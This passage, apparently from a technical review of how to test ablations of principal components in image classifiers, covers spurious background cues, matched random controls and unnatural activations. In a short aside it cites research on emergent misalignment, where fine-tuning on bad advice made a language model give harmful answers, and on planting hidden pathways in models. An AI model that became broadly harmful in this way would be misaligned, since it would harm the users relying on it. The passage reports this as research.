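| Bird or fish | 50% | 50% | <1% | <1% | 1.0 |

Removing 80% of the between-class variance lowers accuracy over all four classes from 98% to 85%. Removing the bird-or-fish axis, which accounts for 10% of the variance, lowers it to 74%, although accuracy on the plants does not change.

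The last column uses distance in a class hierarchy, here the number of levels from the canary up to the nearest category that also contains the wrong label. Salmon is at distance 1 because salmon and canaries are both animals, and the plants are at distance 2. Removing the broad distinction produces fewer errors than removing the narrow one, but the errors are more distant, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

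For ImageNet, the usual hierarchy is WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by category. Classes that share a visual feature can be far apart in WordNet, such as fireboat and fountain, which both spray water. It makes sense to choose the hierarchy, or a list of classes that share the feature, before looking at the results, because almost any new label can seem related in hindsight.

Labels are also a coarse measure, because the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival can shrink a lot before a label changes. In the aircraft classifier that Sharma tested, suppressing a feature everywhere changed no labels but lowered this margin by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.001 for a randomly chosen feature. The correct logit fell by only 0.098, so the strongest rival's logit must have risen by about 0.015.

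The table shows the results of the same subtraction for each of the eight features. The second column shows how many of the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each feature came from a single aircraft family.

| Suppressed feature | Patches from one family | Fall in correct logit | Fall in margin | Change in strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing and engine area of Boeing 747s | 100% | 0.237 | 0.352 | +0.115 |
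| Landing gear of Boeing 737s | 100% | 0.073 | 0.114 | +0.041 |
| Landing gear of Dash 8s | 100% | 0.151 | 0.160 | +0.009 |
| Biplane struts | 98% | 0.121 | 0.186 | +0.065 |
| Business jet windows | 90% | 0.038 | 0.043 | +0.005 |
| Airliner windows | 78% | 0.074 | 0.016 | −0.058 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 78% | 0.081 | 0.033 | −0.048 |
| Housings under the wings | 36% | 0.012 | 0.000 | −0.012 |

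Removing any of the five features concentrated in one family raised the rival's score, while removing any of the three more widely shared features lowered it. This fits the margin formula, since a feature that supports several families also supports the rivals, so removing it lowers their scores too. The changes are tiny, though, and Sharma chose the eight features by hand.

The highest-scoring alternative class can differ between images, and removing components can change it within a single image. To test a specific claim, such as "blue feathers separate blue jays from nutcrackers", it's better to choose the two classes in advance and record the margin between them in every image.

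### Effects of single units on related classes

Researchers mostly asked which classes a unit mattered to before they looked at where predictions went. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) tested all 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, one at a time, on generated pictures of five dog breeds. They changed each unit's activation, used the image generator StyleGAN-XL to turn the altered activation vector into a new picture, and classified that picture.

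Some units changed the average probability of a breed by more than 0.15, and a few did so for several breeds. The most widely shared unit affected visible features such as colour and snout length, and changing it could change the predicted class. No single unit had a large effect on Border Collies. The units' effects were strongly correlated across Chihuahuas, Pugs and Weimaraners, which suggests the classifier recognises these breeds from similar features.

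Damage wouldn't necessarily turn one of these breeds into another. If Chihuahua and Pug have similar weights on a unit, removing it lowers both logits and leaves the margin between them about the same. The study is also indirect evidence about ablation, because the generator may change other things in the new picture.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, removed single units from a ResNet-50, including neuron 39 in the penultimate layer, which responded most strongly to cats' eyes. Removing this neuron lowered accuracy mainly on feline classes, and they saw a similar pattern in a vision transformer. This is good evidence that the neuron matters more for recognizing cats than for recognizing other classes, but accuracy alone doesn't show which labels replaced the correct ones.

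The classes that replace the lost predictions would help to show what the unit contributes. If it supports all cats about equally, the margins between lynx, leopard and tiger should barely change, and the lost predictions should go to animals outside the family. If lynxes are classified as leopards instead, the unit probably carries information that distinguishes between cats, such as the colour or shape of their eyes. Either result would lower feline accuracy.

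### The runner-up objection

A shift to a related class may be weak evidence about the feature that was removed. Related classes tend to have the next-highest logits before ablation, so almost any damage to the top class's logit makes a switch to one of them more likely. For example, if ablation shrinks all the differences between logits by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, but a smaller further disturbance is then enough to move the second-ranked class to the top.

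For example, if the scatter doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the classifier keeps all three axes, about 15% of canaries are classified as salmon and fewer than 2% as oaks. Salmon receives the most errors because it is the class closest to canary, even though nothing has affected the bird-or-fish distinction in particular.

This objection applies to the examples that Stevens and colleagues give. In one, a network labels each part of a beach photograph. When the researchers suppress a "sand" feature, the network relabels the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", which they call "good second choices" when sand is unavailable. Labels in the rest of the picture barely change, so the damage is selective. But if "earth, ground" and "water" were already the second choices, their appearance adds little evidence that the feature represents sand. Similarly, Clark's nutcracker might already have been the second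 choice for the blue jay.

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, added random noise to the activations after every layer instead of targeting a particular feature. They ran each image 1,000 times and counted the predicted labels. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a typical horse image kept its label under moderate noise, but an unusual one was soon classified as "bird" or "airplane". Ren and colleagues describe these as related classes. An airplane isn't obviously related to a horse, so this example also shows why it helps to define "related" in advance.

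In their next, more controlled experiment, they picked two CIFAR-10 classes at random, deleted every image of one, and gave its label to a random half of the other's images. If the classes were horse and truck, for example, half the horses would be labeled "truck", and no real trucks would remain. The two classes therefore had the same visual content, so no visible feature could separate them.

When Ren and colleagues increased the activation noise, predictions moved steadily from the original label to its twin. So damage that targets no feature can still shift predictions to the most similar class, as expected if the objection is right. Noise in the pixels or in the network's weights didn't produce a consistent shift. A fair comparison for an ablation should therefore disturb the same activations as the ablation.

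As noise becomes very strong, however, Ren and colleagues prove that the part of the logits that depends on the image becomes negligible compared with the part that depends on the noise. The predictions then settle into a distribution that is specific to the network and the same for every image. If an ablation is destructive enough to have a similar effect, a class could gain predictions only because it is the network's default. Checking whether the same class also gains predictions from unrelated images would reveal this.

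To answer the runner-up objection, the experimenter can compare the destinations after removing the named component with the destinations after a control removal that changes about as many predictions in the same images. The evidence is the difference between the two sets of destinations. Suppose each removal relabels 200 of 1,000 blue jay photographs, with these invented results:

| New label | Blue-feather component removed | Control direction removed | Difference |
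|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's nutcracker | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | +15 points |
| Indigo bunting | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) | −25 points |
| Other classes | 70 (35%) | 50 (25%) | +10 points |

The control also sends 45% to the nutcracker, so ordinary damage could explain most of the 60% that went there. The indigo bunting is more informative. It gains many predictions from ordinary damage but almost none when the blue-feather component is removed, as we'd expect if blue feathers supported both the original class and the indigo bunting.

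Ablating the control direction should change about as many predictions as ablating the component. A weaker control would change predictions only for the photographs nearest a class boundary, and their runner-up classes may differ from those of other photographs. Choosing a control direction with the same variance as the component may not be enough to match the number of changed predictions.

The experimenter can also record the second-ranked class for each photograph before removing anything. The most useful photographs are those in which the indigo bunting ranked second. If the classifier labels them as nutcrackers after the blue-feather component is removed, but as indigo buntings after the control removal, the original ranking can't explain the difference.

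## A full case: background cues in ImageNet classes

In 2023 Neuhaus and colleagues used principal components to screen all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features. They then removed the features they found from the class scores and tested the result on real photographs. The study includes most of the steps described so far, so we can use it to see how they fit together and where the evidence is weak.

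Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features that can trigger a class by themselves, which they call harmful. For example, many hummingbird photographs in ImageNet contain a feeder. A classifier that becomes a little more confident of "hummingbird" when there is a feeder isn't necessarily making a mistake, since people use context too. The feeder is a harmful feature if the classifier labels a photograph of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", even though it may also recognize hummingbirds without a feeder.

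### Splitting the logit of one class

As mentioned earlier, Neuhaus and colleagues multiply the activation vector a by the weights of class k, neuron by neuron, before they look for components:

ψ_k = w_k ⊙ a

Each entry of ψ_k is a weight in w_k times the corresponding activation in a. The entries sum to w_k · a, and adding the constant b_k gives the logit.

They then take the training images of class k, calculate the average m_k of their weighted vectors, and find the principal components v_1, v_2, … of the deviations from that average. Component l contributes

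α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ_k − m_k))

The second factor is the component score, and the first converts it into units of the logit. The whole logit is then

z_k = (sum of the entries of m_k) + b_k + α_1 + α_2 + …

Suppose there are two neurons with hummingbird weights of 2 and 0.5, and their activations for an image are 3 and 4. The weighted vector is (6, 2), so the logit is 8 if b_k is zero. If the class average is (4, 1), the image deviates from it by (2, 1). Let the components be (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first has a score of 2.2 and entries that add up to 1.4, so it contributes 3.08. The second has a score of −0.4 and entries that add up to 0.2, so it contributes −0.08. Together they contribute 3 to the logit, and the class average contributes the other 5.

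Because v_l appears in both factors, reversing its direction leaves α_l unchanged. The sign of a component's contribution is therefore no longer arbitrary, and a positive contribution always raises the class logit. The constant part includes whatever all the training images of the class share, so this method, like others that use within-class components, misses those shared features.

### Narrowing the components down to 322 features

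The network was a ResNet50 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer despite small pixel changes designed to fool it. It classifies only 57.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with over 80% for most of the other networks in the study. Neuhaus and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy because images synthesised from an adversarially trained network show recognisable things, while those from an ordinary network look like noise.

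With 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer and 1,000 classes, nobody could inspect every component. For each class, they narrowed the list like this:

1. Keep the 128 components with the most variance.
2. For each one, start from a plain grey image and adjust the pixels for 200 steps to make α_l as large as possible, with a limit on the total change.
3. Keep the ten components whose synthesised images get the highest probability for the class.
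4. Show a person each synthesised image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of where in the image the contribution comes from.

The third step selects for harmful features. The adjustments are chosen to raise one contribution, not the class probability. So if they produce a picture of a feeder without a bird and the network still assigns a high probability to "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough for that prediction.

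The person marked a component as spurious if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. Each component took under five seconds, far less than the two minutes that Dey and colleagues needed, presumably because deciding whether a picture shows a hummingbird is easier than naming what it shows. The first labeller marked 337 components. A second labeller checked them, and they discarded the ones they disagreed on, which left 322 components in 230 classes.

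The count by Neuhaus and colleagues isn't an estimate of how many spurious features ImageNet classifiers use. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 630 in 357 classes by inspecting the five neurons that contribute most to each class on average. Their count is higher partly because they didn't require a feature to trigger the class by itself. But when Neuhaus and colleagues applied their own method to the robust network from that line of work, the top five components for "hummingbird" included the feeder and the top five neurons did not. A neuron that contributes a lot on average tends to respond to what most of the photographs share. A feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, so it contributes more to the variance than to the average.

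### Removing a feature from one class only

The removal method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of a class's spurious components from its logit:

z_k′ = z_k − Σ max(α_l, 0)

This is the one-sided removal described earlier, limited to one class's logit. The corresponding direction in the shared activations is w_k ⊙ v_l, because v_l · (w_k ⊙ a) = (w_k ⊙ v_l) · a. Removing that direction from the shared activations instead could change every logit.

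The choice can decide the label. Suppose a bee is sitting on a feeder, with these invented logits:

| | Hummingbird | Bee |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 6 |
| Feeder contribution subtracted from "hummingbird" only | 5 | 6 |
| Feeder direction removed from the shared activations | 5 | 4 |

In the last row, "bee" also loses support, because the direction carries flower-like shapes that are evidence for bees, and the label stays wrong. SpuFix is the better repair here, but it is less useful for finding out what the direction does in the network because it doesn't show which other classes the direction supported. The replacement label is also just the class with the next-highest logit, so the runner-up objection fully applies.

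Other classifiers don't have these components, so SpuFix needs a matching direction in each of them. For each training image of the class, Neuhaus and colleagues multiply the other network's weighted deviation by the image's α_l from the robust network. They then add up the results and scale the sum to length one. Of all directions of length one, this one has the largest covariance with α_l. Finding it requires no new labels or retraining. However, if hummingbird photographs with feeders also tend to have blurred green backgrounds, the matched direction will also pick up the blur.

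### Photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues tested 100 of the features, one per class, on real images. For each feature, they ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by α_l and collected 75 from the top of the ranking. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue but not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway. They named the resulting 7,500 photographs Spurious ImageNet.

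They then measured how well a classifier separates these photographs from real images of the class. For hummingbirds, the separation score is the chance that a random hummingbird photograph from the ImageNet test images gets a higher probability of "hummingbird" than a random feeder photograph from the set. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

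| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

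SpuFix moves the robust network's score about a third of the way from its original value to 1, but moves the first ConvNeXt-L's score less than a tenth of the way. Some individual classes change much more. For "flagpole", where the cue is an American flag, the robust network's score rises from 0.279 to 0.819. The original score means that the network usually gave a flag without a pole a higher flagpole probability than a photograph of a real flagpole.

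Several things probably explain why so much of the problem remains. The labellers saw only ten components per class, and a feature can be spread over more components than they marked. Anything in the class average stays in the logit. The matched directions are also approximate for every network except the original one.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps more than SpuFix does, at least for ConvNeXt-L. ImageNet-21k includes flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus as classes, so a network pretrained on it is trained to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Some of the benefit disappears when the network is fine-tuned on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and one vision transformer's score fell from 0.931 to 0.917.

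A model can score high and still mislabel many images, because the score compares probabilities, not labels. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the pretrained ConvNeXt-L labels more than 70% of the quill-free photographs "quill", yet it scores 0.93 because it gives real quills even higher probabilities.

The robust network loses a little accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute several of its new errors to classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the cropped test image often doesn't show the object. The original network had classified those images correctly by relying on gymnasts and hockey players. The predicted label stayed the same for nearly all other test images, so the cues that are sufficient for a class are mostly not needed to recognize it in ordinary photographs.

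Moayeri and colleagues came closer to measuring how much classifiers need these cues. They ranked each class's images by how strongly the class's spurious features were present, then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on the images with weak cues. Photographs without the usual background might also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose, so the gap is probably an upper estimate of the cue's own effect.

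### Feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus

In the ten feeder and flower photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues show for "hummingbird", the robust network gives the class a probability between 0.78 and 0.94. Two of these photographs show bees on the feeder, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, so the feeder overrides an object that is in the picture. For photographs of graffiti on walls, the network gives "freight car" a probability between 0.79 and 0.97. Eucalyptus and other plants are weaker cues for "koala", with probabilities between 0.36 and 0.74. Three ordinary classifiers also gave all these photographs the same wrong labels, but Neuhaus and colleagues chose only photographs for which this was true.

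A retest on four classifiers gives a better idea of how widely the cues are shared. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often each classifier gave the Spurious ImageNet photographs the wrong class. Two of the four are ordinary ResNet50s trained with different recipes.

| Class (cue) | Robust ResNet50 | ResNet50, version 1 | ResNet50, version 2 | Vision transformer |
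|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder, red flowers) | 93% | 60% | 37% | 33% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 99% | 73% | 89% | 83% |
| Koala (plants) | 48% | 48% | 51% | 39% |
| Fireboat (water jet) | 64% | 67% | 68% | 45% |

Graffiti fools all four classifiers most of the time. The hummingbird cue is much stronger in the robust network than in the others, so a component found in one network can lead us to overestimate how much another relies on the same feature.

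The name "feeder" may also be too narrow. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the photographs that the component retrieved show red flowers. When MaungMaung and colleagues changed the colour of a red flower classified as a hummingbird, the prediction changed. The classifier also labelled a red feeder "hummingbird", but not a backpack in the style of the red flower. These are single examples, but they suggest that the cue is something like a red, flower-shaped object, and that redness alone isn't enough.

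### The water jet shared by fireboats and fountains

A feeder leads the classifier to predict the class it associates with feeders, even for images that belong to no ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues call this a spurious class extension. They distinguish it from a spurious shared feature, which occurs in two classes and leads the classifier to mislabel images of one as the other. Their example of a shared feature is the water jet. Both fireboats and fountains spray water, but the jet appears more often in the fireboat training images. The classifier therefore associates the jet with "fireboat" and gives that label to many fountains with a jet.

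The previous section looked for this kind of movement, but here the presence of a feature causes it. The researchers also produced it deliberately by using an image generator to add water jets to four photographs of fountains. The robust network's prediction changed from "fountain" to "fireboat" each time, with probabilities from 0.53 to 0.98. But the generator was also following the gradient of the fireboat probability, so the jets may not fully explain the changes.

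Subtracting the jet's contribution from "fireboat" leaves the fountain logit unchanged. This seems right for a repair, because a jet of water is arguably part of what makes something a fountain. Removing the jet from the shared activations would probably lower both logits, and the predicted class would depend on which fell more. Counting how many mislabelled fountains return to "fountain" after each removal would measure how much of the confusion comes from this component.

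Moayeri and colleagues found a related effect in some classes, where models did worse on images with strong spurious cues because the cues were more closely associated with another class. Many of those images had the wrong label or contained several objects, so part of the effect comes from errors in ImageNet.

Spurious ImageNet contains few cases like the water jet. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that most of the dataset's features are class extensions. The averages in the table are therefore mainly evidence about images with no correct label among the 1,000 classes, and they provide little evidence about confusion between related classes.

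### Testing a removal on images the same score selected

The rise from 0.630 to 0.763 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Neuhaus and colleagues retrieved the photographs by ranking them on α_l, the same quantity that SpuFix subtracts. The subtraction lowers the logit by 2.9 to 5.9 in the ten hummingbird photographs they show, compared with at most 2.2 in five random hummingbird training images. The separation score would therefore tend to rise even if the component had nothing to do with feeders.

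The starting scores also have a selection problem. Photographs entered the set only if at least two of four classifiers, including the robust ResNet50, made the mistake. A score of 0.630 therefore comes from difficult cases and can't be converted into the share of all feeders that the network would get wrong.

To address the first problem, the researchers selected 30 more photographs without using component scores or predictions. Each shows a feeder, an American flag, or a canal or building of the kind seen with gondolas, but not the class object.

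| Class (10 photographs each) | Wrong predictions before | After | Average class probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | 8 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole | 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

This test is small, but it is the study's best evidence that removing the components reduces the effect of the cues themselves. It also gives a rough idea of how common the mistake is when nobody selects for it, at least in the robust network.

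The classifier relabelled three feeders as "red wine", "lipstick" and "vase". It relabelled five of the seven flags as "parachute" and the other two as ties. None of these labels is close to the original class in a hierarchy of objects, but red wine and lipstick share a colour with the feeders, and parachutes and ties are made of coloured fabric, like flags. With no correct answer available, the classifier probably assigned classes that share other visual features with the picture.

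SpuFix might also work less well on photographs composed differently from ImageNet's. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that such fixes are less certain to work when the object's size or position changes.

### Generating the cue

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) tested the components with generated images in *DiG-IN*. They adjusted the starting noise and text input of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to maximize α_l for the generated image. Unlike the earlier fountain edits, this procedure didn't directly increase the class probability.

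They took pictures of other classes, including a fireboat and an American alligator, and raised a component of "great white shark" that represents water and foam. The surface of the water changed, the fireboat and the alligator stayed visible, and nothing resembling a shark appeared. Even so, the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark". Raising the water-jet component in pictures of other classes produced the label "fireboat".

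The change of label is less surprising than the change in the picture, because α_l is one term of the class's logit, and making it large enough will raise the logit unless other terms compensate. To produce a realistic picture with a high score, the generator had to change the water but didn't have to add a shark, which supports the labellers' name for the component.

Augustin and colleagues also started from pictures of the right class, and raised and lowered the component while penalising changes to the object. For sharks, fireboats, cabbage butterflies and indris (a kind of lemur), the classifier's confidence could rise or fall a lot while the animal or boat hardly changed. Lowering the component comes closer to testing whether the classifier needs the cue. But these are all selected examples, and the generator can show only things it can draw.

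### The same classes in newer models

Newer models still use background cues for these classes. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five multimodal language models on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. Another language model suggested possible cues for each class, and the test compared how often the models recognized the object with and without each cue. For great white sharks, the largest gap ranged from 7 to 21 percentage points across models, with fish, the ocean or a boat as the cue. For indigo buntings, it was at most 7 points. The suggested cues needn't match those found using principal components. Reporting the largest of many gaps also makes the cues look somewhat stronger than they are.

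Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) also found the graffiti cue, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet's freight cars from its passenger cars, using activations from DINOv3, a large image network. They edited one learned feature at a time, turned each edit back into a picture, and counted an edit only if the picture changed the classifier's label and the intended feature had actually changed. Graffiti was among the features that passed, which is consistent with the findings of Neuhaus and colleagues.

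The same was true of a central view down a receding railway track, which had 40 such label changes. The 2023 study had not reported this cue for this class. One round of retraining against it raised the average accuracy, over both classes with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%.

The 2023 screening may have missed the tracks because it looked for features that separate freight cars from 999 other classes, most of which have nothing to do with trains. With passenger cars as the only alternative, a slight difference in how people photograph the two kinds of train becomes useful. Alternatively, the older network may never have used the tracks. Running the two-class test on the robust ResNet50 would help distinguish these explanations.

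## When the drop comes from the damage and not from the feature

SpuFix changes only one class's logit, but most ablations remove a component from the shared activations, which can disturb everything the later layers compute. Suppose that removing a component named "stripes" lowers accuracy on zebra photographs from 95% to 60%. The classifier may have needed the stripes, but accuracy could also have fallen because the removal took out a lot of variance, regardless of what it encoded, produced activations that never occur naturally, or removed some other feature that the classifier needed. The new labels may not help distinguish these causes, since almost any damage tends to make the classifier label zebras as "horse", the usual runner-up.

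### Why a random direction is too weak a control

A common control is to remove a random direction and check that accuracy stays the same. If u is a random direction of length one in d dimensions, the average variance along it is

E[uᵀCu] = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_d) / d

or 1/d of the total. In 2,048 dimensions that is 0.05%, so a component with 10% of the variance has about 200 times as much. Mean ablation moves an activation vector by its component score, and a typical score is the square root of the variance. Removing the component therefore moves a typical image about 14 times as far as removing the random direction does. If accuracy survives the random removal, we learn only that the network tolerates a tiny disturbance.

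*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports how much of the variance different directions account for in five sets of activations. Random directions accounted for 0.049% to 0.259% on average, while a direction trained to predict people's ratings accounted for 1.63% to 4.82%. In every set, the trained direction accounted for more than any of 500 random ones.

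Removing several random dimensions is still a weak control, because k of d dimensions carry only k/d of the variance on average. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a language model on narrow bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. Removing a "persona" subspace throughout training brought this down to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. But the activations have 5,120 dimensions, so even eight random ones would carry only about 0.16% of the variance. The answers stayed coherent, so the model hadn't broken down. However, the removal also abolished the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so its effect wasn't specific to broad misalignment.

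Removing random directions is a fairer control for removing single neurons than for removing leading principal components. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applies a random rotation to a layer, removes one rotated direction at a time, and compares the results with those of removing single neurons. A rotation preserves the total variance, so the rotated directions have the same average variance as the neurons. Neurons mattered more than rotated directions to individual classes, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. A leading principal component has far more variance than the average direction, so the same control would be much too weak for it.

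The control also has to use the same network, because networks differ in how much accuracy they lose to random damage. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) trained image classifiers on partly random labels, then switched off random sets of channels. Networks that had memorised more random labels tended to lose accuracy faster.

### Building a matched control

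The simplest matched control is another component with a similar eigenvalue. If the fifth component has 3.1% of the variance and the sixth has 2.7%, removing the sixth shows roughly what losing that much variance does. But PCA can mix components with nearly equal variance, so the sixth may carry part of the same feature unless both pass the split-half check described earlier.

Mixtures of leading components give many more controls. If the squares of the weights c_j sum to one, the mixture Σ c_j v_j has variance Σ c_j² λ_j. Suppose the top three variances are 16, 10 and 4, and the component under test is the second. The directions (v_1 + v_3)/√2 and (v_1 − v_3)/√2 both have variance (16 + 4)/2 = 10, the same as the second component, and both are orthogonal to it. With more components, the experimenter can draw random weights for all but the component under test and keep the mixtures whose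 variance is within, say, 10% of the target.

This doesn't work for the first component, because no direction at right angles to it has as much variance. One option is to remove only part of its score. Removing 79% of it, or √(10/16), moves the images as far on average as removing the second component completely. Even this comparison works poorly in some layers. Salfati found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after one early block, so no direction outside that pair could match their variance.

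Neuroscientists use a similar method for whole subspaces. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) tested whether monkeys' neurons use separate dimensions for preparing a reach and for making it. Two random sets of dimensions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the researchers drew their random sets for comparison according to the covariance of the recorded activity. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses the same kind of comparison, with 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces.

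For a classifier, one way to get a random direction that carries more of the variance is to draw a vector from a normal distribution with covariance C and scale it to length one. Its average share of the variance is roughly Σλ²/(Σλ)², where the λ are the eigenvalues of C. This is one divided by the effective dimension. The ResNet18 that Yadav cut down to nine components had an effective dimension of 9.8, so a direction drawn this way would carry about 10% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary random direction in its 512 dimensions.

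A control can also be too similar to the direction under test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) added a direction to a language model's activations to make it less sycophantic, and measured an effect of 4.23. They compared this direction with three kinds of control directions, 320 of each, and scaled every direction to disturb unrelated text by the same amount.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Controls that beat the tested direction | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
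|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the top eight components | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Built from the same examples, with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The random mixtures of components were much harder to beat than ordinary random directions. But the four controls that beat the tested direction all had cosines above 0.80 to it, so they were nearly the same direction. A random mixture of eight components also typically has a cosine of about 0.35 to each of them. Leaving the tested component out of the mixture removes this overlap. For tested directions that aren't components, Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines.

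One control direction isn't enough, because removing it might do unusually large or small damage. With B control directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so even a 5% threshold requires at least 19 controls.

If removing the stripe component lowers accuracy by 35 points and removing controls matched for variance lowers it by 5 to 10, the later layers are unusually sensitive to the stripe component. If removing the controls lowers accuracy by 30 to 40 points, the drop from removing the stripe component is normal for the amount of variance removed and isn't evidence that stripes are special. The classifier could still need the stripes, because the controls may carry other features it needs.

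### Activations that never occur naturally

Mean ablation keeps the average activation vector the same, but there may be no real images near that average. If every animal in the set has a stripe score close to 1 or −1, mean ablation changes all the scores to 0, a score none of them had. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a direction at a very unlikely value would probably hurt a network badly. Accuracy after the ablation then depends on how the later layers respond to an unfamiliar input.

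Combining ordinary values can also produce an unfamiliar vector. Grant and colleagues consider points inside a circle of radius r. Combining one point's horizontal coordinate with another's vertical coordinate can give a point outside the circle, up to r√2 from the centre.

A small example circuit shows how an unnatural activation vector can change a classifier's answer. One unit computes max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4), which is zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to the activations of one class-B input raises this unit to 0.5 and changes the label to A. No real class-A input activates the unit, so the new label reveals little about how the circuit normally recognises A. Moving the edited vector back into the region that class-A inputs occupy returns the unit to zero, and the label no longer changes. If an effect disappears in this way, that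 suggests unnatural activations caused it.

A misleading intervention can leave the edited vector closer to natural ones than a sound intervention does, so distance alone is not enough to tell them apart. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions had depended on them. Two measures of distance from natural activations did poorly at detecting the misleading interventions. On one task, the chance that a misleading intervention scored as farther from natural activations than a sound one was only 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5.

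Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while limiting every later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the result disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range but their combination was unnatural, a case Liu and Chen describe as unsolved.

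In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on one task, for directions found by an optimiser that couldn't use the leading principal components. Ablating a principal component is probably less risky, because PCA doesn't search for directions that change the output.

### Keeping the removal within the natural range

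Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to prevent the problem during the removal itself. Their method erases a concept, such as "wearing lipstick", in many small steps:

1. Train a non-linear probe to predict the concept, and calculate which change to an activation vector would most affect the prediction.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and run PCA on those neighbours alone. The leading components show how natural activations vary in that area.
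3. Keep only the part of the change that lies along these local components, with more weight on those with more variance.
4. Limit the step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat from the new position, and retrain the probe every eight rounds to find any trace of the concept that remains.

One experiment compared the strongest version with one that takes unrestricted steps, on 39 combinations of language model and concept. Each version was allowed to lower the accuracy of probes for a second concept by at most three percentage points. The strongest version stayed within this limit in 37 cases, and on average a new probe predicted the erased concept no better than guessing the most common answer. The unrestricted version stayed within the limit in 30 cases, and the new probe still did 9.8 points better than guessing. The unrestricted version lacks both the local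 components and the limits on individual steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes from CLIP's activations on photographs of faces, while trying to preserve the five attributes most correlated with the erased one. Their method stayed within the same three-point limit for 34 attributes, compared with 15 for the strongest earlier method.

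These results come from probes trained on the edited activations, so they don't show whether an image classifier's own later layers handle the edited vectors better. The local PCA also becomes less accurate where natural activations are sparse, which could include the gap between striped and plain animals.

An experimenter could use the same idea to check an ordinary ablation, by projecting the ablated vector onto the local components of its natural neighbours and running the network again. But the nearest neighbours of an ablated zebra vector may come from striped zebras, so the projection could restore the stripe feature. If accuracy recovers, the experimenter needs to check that the stripe score is still near its ablated value.

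### When "hurdle" is partly "stripes"

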